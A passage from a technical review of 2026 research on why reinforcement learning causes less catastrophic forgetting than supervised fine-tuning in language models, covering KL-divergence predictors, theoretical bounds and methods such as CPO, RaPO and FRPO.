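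The researchers trained dozens of models with each method, varying settings such as the learning rate, and kept the ones within 2 accuracy points of the best available trade-off between new and old tasks. As reinforcement learning raised accuracy on the new task, scores on the old ones hardly moved. Supervised fine-tuning could reach similar accuracy, but the models lost much of their earlier ability. The loss was steepest in mathematics, where even a small gain on the new task came with a sharp drop on the old ones. On the chemistry task, the researchers repeated the supervised runs with models of 7 and 14 billion parameters. These started from a higher level but lost earlier abilities in the same way.

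Reinforcement learning differs from supervised fine-tuning in at least two ways. It trains on replies that the current model has just written (on-policy data), and it pushes the model away from wrong replies. To separate these effects, Shenfeld and colleagues tested two hybrids on the chemistry task. In one, the model trained only on its own correct replies, and it forgot roughly as little as with full reinforcement learning. In the other, the model trained on fixed answers from outside, both right and wrong, and it forgot roughly as much as with supervised fine-tuning. The reduced forgetting therefore came from the on-policy data.

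The researchers built a toy task because finding out what predicts forgetting required many more training runs than were practical with a language model. In this task, a small network receives an image of a handwritten digit and must output any digit of the same parity. For an image of a 4, the answers 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8 are all correct, so many different output distributions are equally accurate. The researchers first trained the network on digits and pictures of clothing, then continued with digits alone and measured how much it forgot about clothing. They did about 500 runs for each training method.

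Each measure of change has its own fitted curve relating it to forgetting. All the measures of output change use inputs from the new task. In the table, p is the base model and q is the trained model.

| Measure of change | Variation in forgetting explained, per cent |
|---|---|
| KL(p‖q) | 96 |
| KL(q‖p), the direction used for the necessary change | 93 |
| Total variation | 80 |
| Straight-line distance between output distributions | 56 |
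| Size of the change in weights, three versions | 34 to 58 |
| Size of the change in activations, two versions | 52 to 55 |

Forgetting followed a single curve when plotted against KL(p‖q), so the divergence alone was enough to predict it, regardless of the training method. In the language models, the same kind of curve explained 71 per cent of the variation, and Shenfeld and colleagues attribute the rest to noise in their estimates.

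Given the weak results for activations, the size of an edit may be a poor proxy for harm in activation steering, even though it is easy to measure. COAST's measure of activation change correlated closely with lost accuracy, but the experiment varied the steering strength, which affects both.

### The KL-minimal labels

A close correlation could still arise if some other property of supervised training caused both the divergence and the forgetting. Shenfeld and colleagues tested this by keeping supervised training and changing only its labels. For each digit image, they took the base network's probabilities, removed the wrong answers and rescaled the rest. They then trained the network on labels drawn from this conditioned distribution.

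The network trained this way forgot less than any other, including those trained with reinforcement learning. In a second test, the researchers trained a new network to imitate one already trained with reinforcement learning, and the new network kept as much old knowledge as the one it imitated. So forgetting in the toy task depended on the distribution that training aimed for, and supervised training does not cause forgetting by itself.

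### Why policy gradient stays close

Shenfeld and colleagues also prove that, under certain conditions, reinforcement learning with a pass/fail reward ends at the fully successful model with the smallest KL(q‖p), even without a penalty. The proof treats each update of the standard algorithm, policy gradient, as two steps:

1. Keep only the successful replies from the current model. They follow the current model's conditioned distribution.
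2. Adjust the network to fit that distribution as well as it can.

Repeating the two steps is a known procedure in statistics, and existing results show where it converges if three conditions hold. The distributions that the network can produce must form an exponential family, in which averaging the logits of any two members gives another member. At least one member must succeed every time. Each fit must be exact, or the errors must have a finite sum.

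Neural networks don't meet the first condition, as Shenfeld and colleagues acknowledge. The first two conditions also conflict if taken literally. The proof assumes that every member gives every reply a nonzero probability, so no member can avoid failures completely unless all replies are acceptable. The theorem makes sense only as a statement about a limit that training approaches.

The third condition matters most in practice because ordinary training never completes a fit. It takes one small step towards the target and then draws new replies. The idealised poem model had one adjustable logit per reply, which satisfies the condition on the family, but with small steps the compliment still ended up in 84 per cent of replies instead of 62. Policy gradient therefore tends to stay near the base model but does not necessarily find the nearest solution, which may be why the KL-minimal labels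 beat it.

### A looser link in other models

Chen, Razin and colleagues (*Retaining by Doing*, 2026) ran a similar comparison with four Llama and Qwen models of 1 to 8 billion parameters. The new tasks were following instructions, general knowledge and Countdown, a puzzle in which the model combines given numbers to reach a target. They confirmed that reinforcement learning causes less forgetting. When they trained the 8-billion-parameter Llama model on general knowledge with supervised fine-tuning, it gained 11.1 points on that task and lost 38.5 on the others. With GRPO, it gained 14.6 and lost nothing.

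But the correlation between KL(p‖q) and forgetting was only 0.52. For the two smaller models, the table gives the average loss on other tasks, followed by the divergence on the new task. One supervised method used the model's own correct answers, and the other used answers from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model.

| Loss in points / KL divergence | Supervised, own answers | Supervised, larger model's answers | Reinforcement learning |
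|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-1B, instructions | 6.9 / 52.4 | 26.2 / 61.1 | 1.6 / 2.6 |
| Llama-1B, knowledge | 34.6 / 39.3 | 28.9 / 48.4 | 0.3 / 4.1 |
| Llama-1B, Countdown | 25.3 / 796.7 | 24.2 / 1,254.7 | −0.6 / 70.6 |
| Qwen-1.5B, instructions | 3.0 / 25.0 | 6.2 / 47.8 | 0.6 / 1.5 |
| Qwen-1.5B, knowledge | 14.0 / 3.0 | 11.9 / 9.2 | 0.5 / 0.4 |
| Qwen-1.5B, Countdown | 19.5 / 896.1 | 29.5 / 846.6 | 0.9 / 34.9 |

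In every row, reinforcement learning has both the smallest divergence and the smallest loss of capability. But of the two supervised methods, the one with the larger divergence caused less loss in four of the six rows. Divergence also can't be compared across tasks. Reinforcement learning on Countdown produced a larger divergence in the Llama model than supervised training on general knowledge did, but no loss of capability.

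Part of the gap between 0.52 and the stronger results of Shenfeld and colleagues may come from pooling the three tasks. Divergences on Countdown are more than ten times larger than on the other two, perhaps because they add up over long replies, and a single straight line can't fit all three. Chen and colleagues also estimated each divergence from only 100 examples. Neither pooling nor the small sample explains the reversals between supervised methods on the same task.

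The results for "own answers" fit the theory especially poorly, and they show that aiming for the smallest change doesn't guarantee a small one. Chen and colleagues drew five replies per prompt from the base model, discarded the wrong ones and trained on the rest. These are samples from the conditioned distribution, the target that gave the best retention in the toy task. Yet the Llama model trained on them for general knowledge lost 34.6 points. Its divergence of 39.3 shows that it didn't end up near the target, because a model that gave a correct answer even once in a thousand tries could reach perfect accuracy with a divergence of 6.9 nats in the usual direction. With at most five examples per prompt, the network may have learned the particular examples instead of the distribution behind them. A lower learning rate reduced the forgetting but also much of the gain.

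Sampling fresh answers from the current model at the start of each pass through the data helped considerably. The model then matched or beat ordinary supervised training on the new task, with little or no forgetting. Resampling keeps the data roughly on-policy and takes much less compute than full reinforcement learning.

Chen and colleagues offer an explanation based on a simple simulation in which old knowledge and the new task are two separate humps in a distribution. If the model has only one hump, it must move that hump to learn the new task, and both reinforcement learning and supervised training destroy most of the old knowledge. If it has a spare hump, reinforcement learning moves the spare one and leaves the old one almost intact, while supervised training at a high learning rate also shifts probability away from the old hump. When they placed the new task further from the old knowledge,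 reinforcement learning began to cause forgetting too.

### When reinforcement learning forgets

Experiments on models that interpret images support that prediction. In *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out that earlier tests often used old datasets, which the base model may have seen in training, or a narrow range of tasks. They trained Qwen3-VL models on five recent datasets in sequence, covering medical images, navigation, geometry, visual puzzles and financial charts. The table gives average accuracy measured right after training on each task and again after the last one. GSPO is a variant of GRPO, and CPO is their method.

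| Accuracy after each task / at the end, per cent | 2 billion parameters | 4 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 57.5 / 35.3 | 62.8 / 40.3 |
| GRPO | 55.9 / 44.3 | 59.3 / 48.5 |
| GRPO with a KL penalty | 48.8 / 42.3 | 58.7 / 52.2 |
| GSPO | 64.7 / 49.9 | 70.1 / 55.9 |
| CPO | 65.3 / 53.8 | 69.7 / 67.3 |

Without a penalty, reinforcement learning lost between 11 and 15 points, which is substantial but still less than the 22 points lost by supervised training. Performance also fell on skills outside the sequence. On eleven general benchmarks, the larger model's average fell from 59.5 per cent to 53.1 per cent with GRPO and to 50.9 per cent with GSPO.

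Luo and colleagues trace the problem to where the penalty looks. The usual KL penalty compares the two models on prompts from the current task, but forgetting happens on prompts from earlier ones. They prove a bound for the earlier prompts:

loss in average reward ≤ B · √( (H/2) · K )

B is the range of the reward, H is the maximum length of a reply in tokens, and K is the average divergence per token from the old model to the new one, measured on the old model's replies to the old prompts. With a pass/fail reward and a limit of 200 tokens, a divergence of 0.0001 nats per token means the pass rate can fall by at most 10 percentage points. At 0.01 nats per token, the bound reaches 100 points and no longer rules out any loss. The bound limits the harm from very small changes on the old prompts, but it doesn't imply that larger changes do damage.

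Divergence on the new task indicates divergence on the old ones only if the two sets of prompts are similar enough for the network to process them similarly. This doesn't necessarily contradict Shenfeld and colleagues, who varied the training method but kept the new and old tasks the same, so a run that diverged more on the new task probably also diverged more on the old ones. That correlation may not hold when the tasks differ between runs.

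The penalty made the 2-billion-parameter model learn less and lowered its final accuracy by 2 points. On the 4-billion-parameter model, it cut the loss from 10.9 to 6.5 points and raised final accuracy by 3.7 points. Luo and colleagues conclude that the penalty doesn't reliably help, which fits both results. Their broader statement that it fails to reduce forgetting is too strong for the 4-billion-parameter model.

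CPO instead protects individual weights. After each task, it finds the weights that moved the most and penalises further movement in them. It kept the divergence on earlier tasks well below GSPO's without storing old data. Protecting the same number of randomly chosen weights gave a final accuracy of 56.2 per cent on the 4-billion-parameter model, almost the same as with GSPO. Forgetting evidently depends heavily on which weights change, although the total change in weights predicted it poorly in the toy task.

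Only methods that train the model have this problem. Guidance, output filters and ordinary activation steering don't change the weights, so they affect an unrelated prompt only if they act on it, and a developer can measure directly whether they do.

### Altering the drift while holding the reward fixed

The experiment with KL-minimal labels showed a causal effect in a toy task. *Overcoming Catastrophic Forgetting in Visual Continual Learning with Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (Lou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar intervention on a 2-billion-parameter model that learned to classify images. The model learned 200 classes in ten stages of 20, from five examples of each class, without seeing examples from earlier stages again.

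For each image, the model wrote several answers. An answer's drift is the average log-ratio of the current model's token probabilities to those of the model from the previous stage. Even when all the answers were correct, their drift varied widely. GRPO ignores this difference because the answers earn the same reward. Lou and colleagues therefore tried two variants in the later stages, which changed the rewards when every answer for an image was correct. Rewarding only the answers with below-average drift reduced forgetting, and rewarding only those with above-average drift increased it.

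This is stronger evidence than a correlation because the researchers chose which answers to reinforce. There is still some doubt about the cause, because low-drift answers could also differ in other ways, such as how they reason about the image, and the intervention would have reinforced those differences too.

The full method, RaPO, replaces the cut-off with a bonus of 0.5 · exp(−20 · drift), where negative drift counts as zero. An answer with no drift gets the full 0.5, and one with a drift of 0.05 nats per token gets about 0.18. Forgetting here means the average drop from a stage's best accuracy to its final accuracy.

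| Method | Final accuracy, per cent | Forgetting, points |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO without a KL penalty | 73.6 | 22.9 |
| GRPO with a KL penalty | 74.7 | 20.0 |
| GRPO with a KL penalty and the drift bonus | 82.6 | 8.4 |
| RaPO, which also steadies the size of updates between stages | 85.9 | 4.7 |

The ordinary penalty reduced forgetting by about 3 points, less than the variation between runs with different class orders. Chen and colleagues likewise found that removing the penalty made little difference, except with Llama models learning to follow instructions. These weak effects are not strong evidence against a causal link. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, reinforcement learning caused very little forgetting even without the penalty, so the penalty could prevent little. GRPO without a penalty also caused little forgetting in Shenfeld and colleagues' experiments and in the earlier comparison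 with self-distillation.

The drift bonus did much better than the penalty, although both use the current task's prompts. One reason may be that the bonus acts on the choice between equally good answers, where staying close to the old model does not reduce accuracy. It therefore discourages collateral change, while a penalty on the loss also resists the changes needed to learn the new classes. The stages in this experiment also used the same kind of question about the same kind of picture, so drift on new images was probably a fair guide to drift on old ones.

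The choice of reference model mattered too. Measuring drift from the model before any training, instead of from the previous stage's model, doubled RaPO's forgetting from 4.7 to 9.4 points. The original model had not yet learned the classes that the later model needed to keep.

### More divergence with less forgetting

Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues (2026) report an exception to the rule in *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting*. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model on science questions and identified its circuit, the set of attention heads that carry out the task. They did this by replacing each head's activations with those from an altered question, such as one with the answer options swapped, and keeping the heads for which this changed the answer. The base model's circuit had 297 heads. The circuit contained about 52 per cent of these heads after supervised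 training, compared with 68 per cent after reinforcement learning.

The model trained with reinforcement learning also kept more of its earlier skills, even though its outputs had diverged further from the base model's. The researchers define this divergence on prompts from the older benchmarks, where forgetting occurs, so the choice of prompts can't easily explain why more divergence came with less forgetting. They suggest that a model's outputs can change while it still uses most of the same internal mechanisms.

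The evidence is thin because it comes from one model and one new task, and covers only attention heads. Reinforcement learning started from the supervised model, not the base model, so the comparison shows the effect of adding a second stage of training after the first. Preserved circuits correlated with preserved skills, but the researchers didn't restore or damage a circuit to test whether the skills changed as a result. Shenfeld and colleagues found a similar pattern in how models represent random Wikipedia paragraphs. On a scale where 1 means identical, similarity to the base model was 0.94 after reinforcement learning and 0.56 after supervised training, at about the same accuracy on the new task.

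### Equal divergences, unequal harm

The harm that a given divergence can do depends on where the model started. Sabbaghi and colleagues work out the worst case. If later training may move a model by at most ρ nats in KL(q‖p), averaged over prompts, its average reward can fall by roughly

√( 2ρ · Var(r) )

where Var(r) is the variance of the reward before the change. For a pass/fail reward and a success rate z, the variance is z(1 − z). A change of 0.02 nats can therefore lower a success rate of 50 per cent by about 10 points, but a rate of 95 per cent by only 4 or 5. If the model never fails, no finite divergence in this direction can make it fail, because that would require replies to which it gave no probability.

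Developers might preserve a skill by protecting it before they retrain the model. Sabbaghi and colleagues' method, FRPO, gives extra weight to low-reward replies in training, which makes the model's success more consistent. After further training on code, a model first trained with FRPO had 22 per cent higher accuracy on a mathematics test than one first trained with ordinary GRPO. FRPO helps the model keep its skill through later training without reducing the size of the later change.

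A small change can also matter a great deal while barely affecting the average reward. In the earlier example, a catastrophic reply became a thousand times as likely with only a tiny divergence, and a benchmark of a few hundred questions would probably miss it. In the Qwen model that Chen and colleagues trained on its own answers, a divergence of 3.0 on general knowledge went with a loss of 14 points on other tasks.

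Large changes can be just as misleading, because they don't always reduce capabilities. Suppose developers train a model to end every reply with a courteous line that the base model added once in a million replies. The divergence is at least 13.8 nats on every prompt, nearly 150 times the necessary change in the poem example, but the model could still answer every question as well as before.
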